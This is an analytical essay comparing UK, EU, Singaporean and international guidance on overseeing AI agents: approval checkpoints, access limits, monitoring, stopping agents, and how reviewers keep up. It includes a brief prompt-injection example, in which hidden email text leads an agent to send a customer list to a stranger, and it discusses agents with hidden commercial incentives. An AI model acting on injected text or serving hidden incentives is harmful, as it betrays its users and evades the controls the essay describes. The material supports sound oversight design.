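The CMA, which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), its guidance for businesses, on 9 March 2026 and revised it on 30 October, the day of the joint statement. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but consumer law is. According to the March version, a business that breaks the law could face a fine of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers.

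The CMA says a business is responsible for what its agent does, just as it is for what its employees do, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. This comparison works well for deciding who answers to the customer, because a customer who receives wrong information about her rights is equally badly off whether it came from a person or a program. The FSB abandoned a similar comparison, which it had used in advice about how to manage AI, where the differences between people and agents matter a good deal.

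The CMA borrows the language of staff management when it tells businesses to "train" their agents. It means giving the agent the right data and instructions, testing it before launch and correcting any faults. The CMA also says businesses should tell customers they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, and should not exaggerate what the agent can do.

One of the CMA's examples is an agent that processes refund requests. Its developers must account for customers' legal rights, such as those covering faulty goods, and any better terms the business has promised, such as a longer return period. Someone with appropriate experience should then regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. If the agent has been ignoring the longer return period, the business should quickly correct its instructions or workflow. Quick correction matters most when an agent deals with many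 people or with vulnerable customers.

The CMA calls this having a "human in the loop", but its examples describe looser oversight than Singapore's 2020 category of the same name, which leaves every action to a person. In the CMA's examples, a person regularly reviews the agent's work, and in the refund example may well do so after customers have received their answers. A business could therefore follow the CMA's examples without any approval checkpoints.

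Regular review can work well if the reviewer checks the decisions where mistakes are likely. For example, a shop's agent might handle 1,000 refund requests a week, refuse 100 of them and be wrong about 20 of those refusals. A reviewer who reads 50 of the 1,000 requests at random has more than a one-in-three chance of missing all 20 mistakes. If she reads 50 of the refusals instead, she will almost certainly find several. The CMA suggests no sample size, so businesses have to choose their own.

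### A personal agent that switches suppliers

The CMA has also looked at agents that act for consumers. The law firm Ashurst describes an example from a CMA policy paper of a personal shopping and finance agent that monitors prices, negotiates offers, switches providers and makes purchases. The agent could save its user time and effort, but it could also make a bad switch, fail to explain its limits or have hidden incentives. The safeguards include accepting liability for what the agent does, training it to disclose important information clearly, and requiring confirmation.

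An agent can make a bad switch without making an obvious error. Someone might pay £35 a month for broadband and ask her agent to find something cheaper. The agent switches her to a two-year contract at £24 a month, but leaving the old contract early costs £120, so she saves nothing overall for almost 11 months. If she was planning to move house in the spring, she is worse off, even though the agent did what she asked.

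A confirmation request would help only if it included the £120 fee and the contract length. Almost anybody would say yes to "Switch to a cheaper deal?" UK law usually gives consumers 14 days to cancel a service bought online, so the mistake is partly reversible, but she has to notice it in time, and her old supplier may not offer her the same price again.

Hidden incentives are harder for a user to detect, because an agent that earns its supplier a commission may still recommend a decent deal. The March version of the CMA guidance calls for businesses that offer AI comparison services to disclose clearly how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranked the results and any links with suppliers. An agent that buys without showing the user a list of results would need to provide this information some other way, preferably before the user lets it spend anything.

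### The launch of Meta's Muse

The CMA applied these ideas to a real product on 24 November 2026, when Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK. In a statement that day, CMA (2026) said it had discussed Muse with Meta for several weeks and that Meta had changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer, but it did not say which terms had changed. The discussions were continuing, and the CMA said it would act if it had concerns about how Muse worked in practice.

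The statement sets out what suppliers of personal agents have to get right:

- They have to tell people about the agent's risks and limitations when they sign up.
- While people are using the agent, they need information at the right moment about what it means to give it more access or more autonomy.
- Users must be able to control the agent easily and understand how their choices will affect what it does.
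- The advertising, the terms and the agent's actual behaviour must be consistent, and the terms must not contain surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

Consistency may be the most demanding of these. A company could advertise an agent that "takes care of everything" but require users in its terms to check every purchase. The CMA would compare the two, and under the Consumer Rights Act 2015 an unfair term does not bind the consumer. The company would have to promise less in the advertisement or take on more of the responsibility.

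The CMA also advises consumers, in some cases jointly with the ICO, to check how much an agent can do without asking, find out whether a permission covers one task or continues indefinitely, and review their settings regularly. It says they can start with the most limited mode and allow more as they get used to the agent. This resembles the gradual roll-out that the six cyber agencies recommend to organisations.

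An organisation can give that job to trained staff, but a consumer has to do it alone, often on a phone, with a product they have never used before. The CMA recognises that suppliers will always know far more than their customers about how an agent works, and it makes suppliers responsible for acting on the risks. Default settings therefore matter more than advice, because many people will never change them. An agent that starts in its most limited mode protects even those who don't read the guidance.

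### What the FCA expects

On 24 November, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It sets out the FCA's expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer agents in financial services. Many of these technology providers and platforms have never dealt with a financial regulator. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA says agents need clear limits to protect consumers, and that it has outlined good and poor practice for firms.

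The FCA had started to collect examples of good practice earlier. Its *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October and updated on 1 December, draws on the regulator's supervision of firms and on two schemes in which companies try out AI with its support. These examples are not rules, and a firm can meet its obligations in other ways.

The binding requirements come from existing rules. Under the Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, financial firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm. They must also monitor those outcomes and be able to show the FCA what they found. An insurer whose AI agent sells travel policies would need to know whether customers got suitable cover. Records showing the agent followed its instructions would not be enough if many customers with heart conditions had bought policies that excluded those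 conditions.

Clear limits also help to settle who pays for a mistake. UK banks must generally refund payments that a customer did not authorise. If a customer gives her agent general permission to shop and it buys the wrong thing, the bank may argue that she authorised the payment, and she may disagree. Permission for "one train ticket to Leeds on Friday, up to £60" leaves much less room for dispute. It also lets software block the purchase of a Saturday ticket.

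### When an agent product needs authorisation

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business needs FCA authorisation or an exemption to carry out a regulated activity in the UK. Doing so without either is a criminal offence. Separate rules cover payment services. The requirement depends on the activity and applies to the business behind the agent, so using AI doesn't change whether authorisation is needed. The table gives the usual position for some things a personal agent might do, though the details of a product can change the answer.

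| What the agent does | Usual position |
|---|---|
| Explains in general terms how pensions work | No authorisation |
| Recommends a particular fund to its user | Authorisation for investment advice |
| Chooses and trades investments for its user | Authorisation to manage investments |
| Arranges car insurance | Authorisation for insurance distribution |
| Introduces its user to a lender | Authorisation for credit broking |
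| Collects balances from accounts at several banks | Registration or authorisation for account information services |
| Tells a bank to make a payment from its user's account | Authorisation for payment initiation |
| Compares sofas and orders one | None for the shopping, though the method of payment may matter |

A conventional product normally stays in one row because its developers decide what it can do, but a general-purpose agent can cross several rows in one conversation. Someone might ask it how pensions work, then ask which fund it would pick, and then tell it to buy, although its supplier may have planned only for the first question.

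The supplier can obtain authorisation, pass the user to an authorised firm at the second question, or stop the agent there. A disclaimer in the terms that the agent does not give financial advice would be a poor defence if the agent then recommended a fund by name. A technical block is safer, but it has to detect the request however the user words it. "Put my savings somewhere better" could mean a higher-interest account or a portfolio of shares, and the agent may have to ask which before the supplier can tell whether the request involves a regulated activity.

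## Where the documents agree and where they differ

The main official documents on AI agents recommend many of the same measures. They differ more on what an agent is, how far people can keep up with one, and whether an organisation should use one at all.

### The measures compared

In the table, "detailed" means the issuer gives specific steps, criteria or examples, and "mentioned" means it raises the measure but says little about how to apply it. A dash means no rating. The ICO column covers its January report. The last column covers the October joint statement by four UK regulators and what the CMA and the FCA published around the same time.

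None of these texts creates a new legal duty. Singapore's framework is voluntary, the ICO's report is exploratory, and the six cyber agencies and the FSB give non-binding advice. The AEPD and the UK regulators can, however, enforce the existing laws they explain.

| Measure | IMDA | AEPD | ICO | Six cyber agencies | FSB | UK joint statement and related texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set before deployment | Detailed | Detailed | Mentioned | Detailed | Mentioned | Mentioned |
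| Approval checkpoints | Detailed | Detailed | Mentioned | Detailed | Detailed | Mentioned |
| Least privilege | Detailed | Detailed | Mentioned | Detailed | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Staged roll-out | Detailed | Mentioned | Mentioned | Detailed | – | Mentioned |
| Monitoring | Detailed | Detailed | Mentioned | Detailed | Detailed | Mentioned |
| Stopping and undoing | Detailed on stopping only | Detailed | Mentioned | Detailed | Mentioned | – |
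| Checks on the human reviewer | Detailed | Detailed | Mentioned | Absent | – | Mentioned |
| Responsibility stays with the organisation | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Mentioned | Detailed | Detailed |

Some of these ratings are generous. The FSB and the UK regulators count as mentioning least privilege because they discuss limits on an agent's transactions or permissions.

The issuers agree most closely on responsibility, and none suggests that an organisation can pass the blame to its agent. They differ most on the human reviewer. The AEPD describes who is fit to review an agent's work, and IMDA suggests how to measure reviewers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partners rely on human approval for the most dangerous actions but recommend no check on the people who approve them.

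The documents also differ on how to handle actions that are hard to undo. IMDA mainly focuses on care beforehand, so these actions need approval. The AEPD and the six agencies also want ways to reverse changes afterwards, such as restoring an earlier version of the agent. A company that followed only IMDA's guidance could have a good procedure for shutting an agent down but no plan for repairing what it had already done.

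### Whether people can supervise agents at scale

IMDA says that people cannot continuously oversee every agent workflow. The FSB seems to share this view. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the limits of human review at scale shaped the oversight recommendations in the FSB's June draft. The ICO was unsure whether organisations could keep up. The six agencies describe agents as systems meant to run without continuous human intervention, yet their controls include mandatory human approval of decision-making steps.

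Nobody expects a person to watch everything, but the agencies disagree about how thorough the remaining reviews must be. The AEPD sets the highest standard, under which reviewers need enough time for each decision and access to relevant facts that the agent ignored. That is reasonable when an agent refuses someone credit, but unworkable for every database query. IMDA tries to make reviews quick by keeping requests short and easy to understand. An organisation that wants to follow both will have to send its reviewers fewer requests.

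The AEPD's standard follows from its role as an enforcer of the GDPR. Under Article 22, a careless sign-off can leave a significant decision unlawful. IMDA's framework is not based on such a rule, so a careless sign-off is a weakness in the organisation's controls but not in itself a breach of the law.

### Whether AI may watch AI

All the issuers that discuss using AI agents to oversee other agents accept the idea to some extent. The ICO thinks supervisor agents may become necessary, and IMDA and the AEPD both suggest using agents to monitor other agents. The six agencies suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first one carries them out, and having redundant agents check one another's outputs.

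The harder issue is whether an AI system's approval can replace a person's. The six agencies, otherwise the most cautious, allow this for moderate-stakes actions if several AI agents approve. Suppose an agent is about to change a customer's delivery address. IMDA counts editing sensitive data, such as personal information, as high-stakes, so a person would approve the change. The six agencies might consider the stakes moderate and accept the approval of other AI agents.

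A case study in IMDA's framework shows the appeal and the limits of AI review. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that answers security questionnaires with hundreds of questions. At a financial institution in Hong Kong, it cut a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. A second language model judges whether each answer fits the evidence, and the system also scores each answer on separate metrics. The run ends if the agent fails to pass both checks within three attempts.

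During development, the agent gave inaccurate answers because it used expired documents. Cyber Sierra fixed this by organising the documents so that the agent received only current ones. This fixed rule about sources was a better remedy than a judge, which may well approve a wrong answer if it reads the same expired documents.

### "Use with safeguards" or "avoid unless needed"

The documents differ in how far they encourage adoption. Singapore's ministry, MDDI, launched the framework to help enterprises deploy agents responsibly, and IMDA wants them to adopt agents "with greater confidence". The FSB reminds financial institutions that not adopting AI has risks too. The AEPD warns against both irrational rejection and uncritical acceptance. The six agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether they need agents at all.

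These positions lead to different conclusions about a payroll agent in another of IMDA's case studies. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses the agent to calculate salaries, check expense claims and pay staff. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may pay. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. The same hardware holds the salaries and bank details, which the agent never sees.

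IMDA presents this as an example of good technical controls. But payroll is sensitive and not low-risk in the ordinary sense of those terms, so the six agencies' advice appears to rule it out.

How far IMDA and the six agencies differ depends on whether an organisation judges the risk before or after it adds safeguards. IMDA asks organisations to decide whether they can accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The six agencies don't specify which risk they mean. If they also mean the remaining risk, the two positions are fairly close, and Terminal 3 could argue that its agent qualifies. If they mean the risk of the task itself, payroll is off limits however good the hardware is.

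The stricter reading is easier to defend for systems that control power or water, because a failure could be catastrophic and the agencies doubt that anyone can yet reliably validate an agent's security. It seems excessive for a payroll system with a hard spending limit, because the company knows roughly how much it could lose.

Part of the difference comes from the issuers' roles. The six agencies protect national security and critical infrastructure, and they wrote partly for organisations that already use agents in defence. They would share the blame for a serious attack but get little credit if agents saved an office time. IMDA promotes Singapore's digital economy and regulates parts of it. The companies it thanks for feedback include Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, all of which sell agents. These companies would have had little reason to argue for fewer agents, though that doesn't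 make IMDA's advice wrong.

An issuer's role does not fully explain the differences between the documents, and national AI policy probably matters as well. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore does much the same job as the six agencies, yet IMDA's OpenClaw case study, which draws on the Singapore agency's experience, lists financial transactions among the actions a person could approve.

### Employee, user account or untrusted component

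The documents also describe agents differently. The FSB called AI "synthetic employees" in its June draft but dropped the comparison in October. The CMA still compares agents with employees when it explains who is responsible to the customer. The AEPD treats an agent as a means of processing data, and the controller remains responsible for it as for any other means.

IMDA's rules on access treat an agent more like an extension of a user's account, since users should not be able to give it more access than they have themselves. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had an outside firm test whether its internal agent respected such limits. The testers used seven user accounts across four areas of the business. For example, if someone with access only to property data asked about a hotel's quarterly revenue, the agent should not reveal it.

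The six agencies come closest to treating an agent as an untrusted component. They assume it may behave unexpectedly, so they want to isolate it, check its requests and keep it from changing its own logs. They note that governance designed for people does not always work for agents, but they still borrow from how staff are managed. They recommend dividing duties among agents and giving each one a trust score that falls when it behaves strangely.

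These comparisons are mostly compatible because they serve different purposes. Comparing an agent with an employee helps decide who is liable for its mistakes. Comparing it with a user account helps decide what it may access, and treating it as an untrusted component helps limit the damage if someone hijacks it.

Problems arise when an organisation relies on only one of these rules. Suppose a sales manager may email the customer list to a printing firm. Under IMDA's rule about users' permissions, her agent could have the same right. But invisible text in an email might trick the agent into sending the list to a stranger, which the manager would not do. The agent should therefore have no more permissions than she has, and usually fewer. The AEPD's Rule of 2 would catch this case because the agent has all three risky properties.

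### Who sets the approval threshold

IMDA, the AEPD, the six agencies and the FSB all leave organisations to decide when an agent needs approval. The six agencies say explicitly that the agent must not decide this itself. The documents differ on how much an organisation must justify its choice and how much users can change it.

The AEPD wants controllers to document how much autonomy they give an agent and justify that choice with evidence, which suits an authority that may later investigate them. The FSB can't investigate or fine banks, so it calls for clear, risk-based triggers and leaves enforcement to national supervisors.

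IMDA and the AEPD let users add their own limits to the organisation's. In Tencent's CodeBuddy, users can also loosen the defaults. Users who can only add limits cannot weaken the organisation's protection. A cautious organisation could let users tighten the limits freely but require permission to loosen them.

For a consumer's personal agent, the supplier's default settings largely determine the threshold.

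Terminal 3's arrangement is a good model for organisations. The person who sets the payroll limit knows roughly what the total should be, resets the limit each month, and does not rely on the agent to respect it. A limit set only at launch would become too high or too low as staff joined and left.

### Which issuers borrowed from which

Agreement between issuers is stronger evidence for a measure if they reached it independently, but some did not. The AEPD lists IMDA's framework in its references, and their approval checkpoints are nearly identical. Both also suggest, in the same order, alerts for unauthorised access and repeated failed tool calls, data science to find unusual sequences of actions, and agents that monitor other agents. As a privacy example, the AEPD adds an alert for when an agent opens specially protected data without needing it.

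Spain's AEPD almost certainly borrowed from Singapore's IMDA, rather than the reverse. IMDA published its first version in January, about four weeks before the AEPD's guidance, and its May version does not list the AEPD among its sources.

The AEPD and IMDA also cite the same academic paper on levels of autonomy, by Feng and colleagues. The paper describes five levels, but both regulators list the same four, so the AEPD probably took its list from IMDA rather than directly from the paper.

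IMDA adapted its description of an agent's parts from GovTech, the AI company Anthropic and the draft addendum by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. It also thanks the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), one of whose officials led the FSB's work on AI. The FSB's June draft cites MAS alongside authorities in Hong Kong, Japan, Switzerland and Canada. These links show that the issuers were in contact, but not that the FSB copied any particular recommendation.

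IMDA and the six agencies both want human approval for actions that are hard to reverse, limits that do not depend on the agent's cooperation, and a gradual roll-out. Their agreement is more convincing because neither lists the other's guidance. The agencies' further reading consists mostly of their own publications and technical standards, and it also omits the AEPD. IMDA's May version came out later in the same month as the agencies' guidance.

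Even these two are not fully independent, because both refer to work by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The AEPD does too, so a gap in OWASP's work could reappear in all three. Officials may also have talked to one another without saying so in the documents.

All six columns in the table include approval checkpoints, but they represent about three or four separate judgements. The ICO's suggestion that agents ask permission for larger purchases is probably independent of IMDA's guidance, because the ICO's report preceded IMDA's first version. But the ICO is one of the four regulators behind the UK joint statement, so the columns for its report and the statement overlap.

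### What nearly all of them leave vague

The documents contain very few numbers that organisations can apply. IMDA mentions a delivery route twice as long as the median, but only as an example, and the AEPD recommends a hard limit on an agent's steps without suggesting a figure. The more useful numbers come from companies, such as Cyber Sierra's three attempts or the audits Dayos carries out every two weeks.

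Better Markets, a US non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, raised a related concern about the FSB's June draft. It found the practices generally clear but worried that firms could not tell from a non-binding menu what the FSB expects of them. The October call for approval triggers partly addresses this, although firms still choose the figures.

Regulators could ask each organisation to set its own thresholds and test whether it meets them, since universal thresholds would suit few organisations. The AEPD's demand that organisations document how much autonomy they choose to give an agent is a step towards this.

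An organisation could start with the reviewer's workload, turning the AEPD's requirement of enough time into a staffing figure. If a careful review takes five minutes and a reviewer has six hours a day for reviews, she can handle 72 requests a day. An organisation that expects 300 a day needs five reviewers, or an agent that sends fewer requests. Without this calculation, a manager may discover that the team is too small only after it has started approving everything.

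The issuers are also vague about how quickly an agent must stop. The six agencies want people to be able to interrupt a task, and the AEPD wants automatic circuit breakers, but neither gives a time limit. An agent that makes two payments a second would make 20 more during a ten-second delay, and 600 more if the company had to wait five minutes for an engineer.

An organisation can base its time limit for stopping an agent on the loss it is willing to bear. If the agent made two wrong payments a second and the organisation could tolerate 50, it would have to stop the agent within 25 seconds of the first one. That would almost certainly require an automatic stop, because few people could notice an alert, understand it and act in that time.

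## How far the guidance departs from rules for decision-support tools

When a tool only gives advice, a person makes every decision, but most of an agent's actions go ahead without anyone reviewing them. The new guidance allows this, so it differs greatly from Article 22 of the GDPR but is fairly close to Article 14 of the AI Act.

### An invented refund agent

Suppose an online electronics shop in the EU uses an agent for refunds. The shop receives 400 requests a day, and the agent takes five actions on each. It reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy, issues or refuses the refund, and emails the customer. That makes 2,000 actions a day.

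If people spent two minutes reviewing each action, they would need about 67 hours a day. Clerks could handle the requests themselves in 53 hours, at eight minutes each, so the shop would do better without the agent. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of using an agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls such approval "impossible by construction", though for this shop it would be possible but uneconomic.

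If the shop requires approval only for the largest payments, which make up 3 per cent of the agent's actions, it has 60 reviews a day, or two hours of work. If the agent gets 1 per cent of its actions wrong, the other 1,940 contain about 19 mistakes a day that nobody reviews. If each mistake affects a different customer, nearly one customer in 20 has a problem. The 60 reviewed payments contain only about three mistakes every five days, so reviewing them helps prevent the most expensive errors but hardly reduces the total number.

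### Five points of comparison

The table shows how the older rules and the new guidance apply to the shop. Article 22 is binding now. Article 14 is law, but before December 2027 it will not apply to any way the shop might use the agent. The guidance creates no new duties.

| | Article 22 of the GDPR | Article 14 of the AI Act | New guidance on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people review | Each refund decision that significantly affects a customer | The system's behaviour and output | The chain of actions behind a refund, and the agent's access to payments and records |
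| When | Before the decision takes effect, or afterwards if the customer contests it | While the agent is in use | Before launch, at checkpoints during operation, and in later audits |
| Who reviews | A person with the authority and competence to change the decision | Trained people | People, monitoring software and sometimes other agents |
| What the reviewer can do | Change the decision | Override or reverse an output, or stop the system | Approve selected actions, reduce access, stop the agent and undo changes |
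| How to judge success | Whether a person was meaningfully involved in that decision | Whether people can oversee the system effectively | Test results, reviewers' records and the size of the possible loss |

### What to review, and when

A clerk using a tool that recommends refunds has one output to check. If an agent handles the refunds, she may also need to check how it reached its decision, because a refusal that looks sensible could be based on the wrong purchase.

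Some harm shows up only across many actions. Baum, Kiener and their co-authors describe an agent that manages a research-group leader's email and declines low-priority meetings. Each refusal may look reasonable, but together they cut a student off from supervision. The shop's agent might similarly ask for extra photographs whenever a customer writes in poor French. After a month, these customers could be waiting twice as long for their money as everyone else. The shop would discover this only by comparing groups of customers, after many had already waited.

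The guidance deals with unreviewed actions partly by limiting what the agent can do. For example, software could allow refunds only to the card used for the order, and only up to the order's price. These limits would apply to all 1,940 unreviewed actions. If refunds averaged 40 euros, 19 mistaken payments a day would cost the shop about 760 euros. The limits would not help a customer whose refund the agent wrongly refuses.

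In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a gate, where nothing happens until a person acts, from a switch, where the system goes ahead unless a person intervenes. A refund that waits for a clerk's approval has a gate, while one that goes out after ten minutes unless the clerk objects has a switch. Baum and Laux read the wording of Article 22 as requiring a gate, and Article 14 as requiring a switch that someone is ready and able to use.

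Requiring human approval before an AI agent acts is not always safer. A well-prepared supervisor who can stop the agent may protect customers better than a clerk who approves everything without reading it.

Baum and Laux also accept limits set in advance as human involvement, if someone adapts them to the particular deployment and revises them after seeing how the agent behaves. By that standard, a refund cap that the shop sets at launch and can never change is part of the product's design, not human oversight.

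### Who reviews, and with what powers

The six cyber agencies suggest that several agents could approve moderate-stakes actions, but this can't replace a person where either EU article requires one. The shop could still use a second agent to screen small refunds.

Agents often ask their own users for approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says this blurs the distinction between user and overseer. The clerk who approves the shop's 60 largest payments also has to clear the queue, so she has a reason to approve quickly. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer who looks at patterns across many decisions. A manager with no queue to clear could check samples of both the clerk's approvals and the 1,940 actions she never saw.

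The guidance differs little from Article 14 on what a reviewer can do, since the article already covers overriding, reversing and stopping. It mainly adds finer controls, such as withdrawing a single permission. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) proposes another, in which the system holds back only the steps that depend on an action awaiting approval. If a 900-euro refund is awaiting approval, the agent could still record that the laptop is back at the warehouse, but it would not tell the customer that her money is on its way.

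Legislators have paid less attention to how an organisation should carry out a stop. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the law professor Oren Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to restart. Article 14 does not specify who may use its stop button or on what evidence. The shop would have to decide whether a clerk may stop the agent on a Saturday night, who deals with the half-finished refunds, and who can turn the agent back on.

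### How to judge success

Article 22 applies to individual decisions. If nobody was meaningfully involved in a significant refusal, and the shop had no legal ground for automating it, a good record on the other 399 requests would not make that refusal lawful.

Article 14 is more about what people are able to do. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) puts it, a human need not be present but must be able to override the system. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) turns this into checks, such as whether an operator can take control at any time and whether the system records its actions. The shop could pass both checks even if its supervisor never opens the dashboard. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests the more searching question of how often someone monitors the system and whether that is enough to detect a fault in time.

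The guidance comes closer to measuring whether oversight happens, at least where IMDA suggests tracking reviewers' override rates and response times. Nannini and colleagues argue that Article 14 requires similar evidence, because oversight has to be effective while the system is in use. They say providers need a record of each proposed action, the person notified, and that person's decision and reasons. *Article 14 at runtime*, a community post on the European Commission's Futurium website, also argues for evidence on each action, though the post does not represent the Commission's view. If these readings are right, Article 14 and the guidance differ little on this point.

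That would be a lot of paperwork for 2,000 actions a day. The shop could log all of them automatically and ask for written reasons only when a person approves or refuses one.

### What each text would ask of the shop

Under Article 22, the shop first has to work out which refusals have a significant effect. Refusing 15 euros for a phone case is unlikely to, but refusing a student 1,200 euros for a new laptop that arrived broken might.

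If the agent refuses 40 requests a day and ten of those refusals are serious, the shop could have someone with the necessary authority decide those ten. At ten minutes each, that would take 100 minutes a day. Otherwise, the shop would need one of the article's grounds for automating them, with the safeguards that go with it.

As with the bank's disputed card payments, a checkpoint for large payments would miss all ten refusals, so the shop would need another checkpoint for large claims.

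Article 14 would impose no requirements on an ordinary refund agent, even after it takes effect. Nannini and colleagues list transparency and data-protection duties for customer-service agents that process refunds, but treat these agents as high-risk only if they are part of credit or insurance decisions.

The shop could change this unintentionally if it also sold on instalments and started using the agent to judge which customers can be trusted with credit. The AI Act lists assessing creditworthiness as a high-risk use. If the shop had bought the agent as an ordinary customer-service product, the shop would now count as the provider and take on the duties of the company that built it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the original supplier must then help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its product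 for high-risk use. From December 2027, the shop would have to make sure the agent's design meets Article 14.

Under the new guidance, the shop should start with small refunds, restrict the agent's access, require approval for selected actions, log what the agent does, rehearse a shutdown and check the reviewers. This advice applies whether or not a refund is significant or the agent is high-risk, so it covers more cases than either article. However, the shop doesn't have to follow it.

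### Do limits on power replace the review of decisions?

There is a good case that the guidance departs from the rules for decision-support tools. Article 22 requires human judgement in significant decisions unless the controller has a ground for automating them. The guidance would let 97 per cent of the shop's actions go ahead without it, and relies heavily on restricting what the agent can do. A spending limit caps the loss from a wrong refund, but it doesn't check whether the refund is right, as a human reviewer would try to do.

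On this view, Article 14 is out of date too. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that stopping the agent or reversing its actions is technically feasible. Someone has to specify in advance what should trigger a kill switch, which is difficult if the agent works in unfamiliar situations. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, and there may not be one after an irreversible action. Futurium's *The Interposition Problem*, another community post, says Article 14 was designed for systems whose recommendations a person reviews before acting, and that oversight needs to be redesigned for agents.

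The opposing view is that Article 14 was never mainly about approving decisions. Nannini and colleagues point out that it does not generally require a person to intervene before each decision. Apart from the special rule for biometric identification, the kind of oversight required depends on the risk that remains after other safeguards. Reviewing actions afterwards may be enough, unless an irreversible action would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

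Article 14's wording on automation bias also supports this view. It mentions the bias "in particular" for systems that give information or recommendations, so the provision covers other high-risk systems too. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) likewise describes the task as making existing, fragmented duties work for agents rather than creating accountability from scratch.

Baum and colleagues go through the article's requirements one by one and propose that a person set an agent's rules and limits in advance, inspect what it did, and revise them. Comparing the agent's record with its limits helps people monitor it, as the article requires. Tripwires that hand a case to a person help them intervene. For instance, the shop could have the agent refer any customer it is about to refuse for the second time in a month to a person.

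Even limits on an agent's power have a basis in the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues derive them from Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which they say requires controls outside the model to block forbidden actions. The guidance makes these limits central to oversight, while the Act treats them as a security measure.

The second view is more convincing where Article 14 applies, because the guidance differs from that article mainly in emphasis. It departs further from Article 22 by replacing the review of many decisions with limits on the agent's power.

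The objection from Gardhouse and colleagues remains important, but it concerns whether anyone can comply more than what the article covers. If nobody can follow or stop a high-risk agent, the law may keep it off the market. Baum and colleagues say organisations should postpone high-risk deployments until effective oversight is possible. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

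Gardhouse and colleagues' second criticism is harder to answer. They argue that Article 26 does not clearly oblige deployers to carry out the oversight measures that the provider has specified. Providers must design systems for oversight, but Article 26 places lighter duties on deployers, who must follow the instructions, assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if certain risks arise.

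Baum and colleagues read Article 26 more strictly, because it requires deployers to take appropriate measures to use the system according to its instructions. The stricter reading seems better, since the article also refers to deployers implementing the oversight measures that the provider indicates. But under this reading, a deployer's duty depends heavily on what the provider wrote. A shop whose manual requires it to review 50 refusals a week has much clearer instructions than one whose manual only requires it to "supervise appropriately". The new guidance addresses deployers directly and in much more detail, which may be its most useful addition to Article 14.

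### Following the guidance and still breaking the law

Voluntary guidance cannot relax a statutory duty, because only a legislature or a body it has empowered can do that. Postponing Article 14 of the EU AI Act required a new EU law. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the postponement left the human oversight obligations themselves unchanged.

The shop could follow much of IMDA's framework, including a checkpoint on large payments, and still break Article 22 through its ten serious refusals a day. A careful reader might avoid this, because IMDA also suggests checkpoints for actions that may create legal liability. But the shop can't use a Singaporean framework to determine which refusals EU law covers, and following the framework would be no defence if the shop got this wrong.

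The guidance also manages risk across many actions, while the law often protects each person separately. A customer entitled to a refund keeps that right even if the agent gets 99 per cent of its actions right. If five of the 19 unreviewed mistakes each day are wrongly refused refunds, more than 1,800 customers a year don't get money the shop owes them.

Shops could keep many wrongful refund refusals from becoming breaches by correcting them quickly. When a customer cancels an online purchase under EU law, the shop generally has 14 days to return her money. An easy way to reach a person who can overturn a refusal would therefore help both the shop and the customer. The shop should also look for wrongful refusals itself, since many customers will not complain.

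Following the guidance can still help in a legal dispute. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new rules on liability for defective products, which also cover software. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that the rules include duties to disclose evidence, and that courts may presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The rules do not cover purely financial losses such as a refused refund, but they could apply if an agent destroyed a customer's family photographs. A developer that kept good logs might use them to show that its agent was not at fault, though the customer could also use them to prove the opposite.

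## Evidence on whether the recommended measures work

Most of the evidence on approval checkpoints comes from coding agents, because their developers can log every request and answer. The evidence on access limits and monitoring comes mainly from accidents during AI developers' own tests. Much of this evidence is directly relevant to the recommended measures, although none of it was collected to assess the official guidance.

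### How often people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default before running a command or changing a file (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automated check would handle most of them instead.

That rate does not prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe. IMDA's override rate has the same weakness. But when Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 per cent of the time. Some of those rejections probably reflect preferences rather than safety concerns, since a user can reject a safe plan because it would build the wrong thing. The figure is still encouraging for NIST's idea of approving a "flight plan" in advance.

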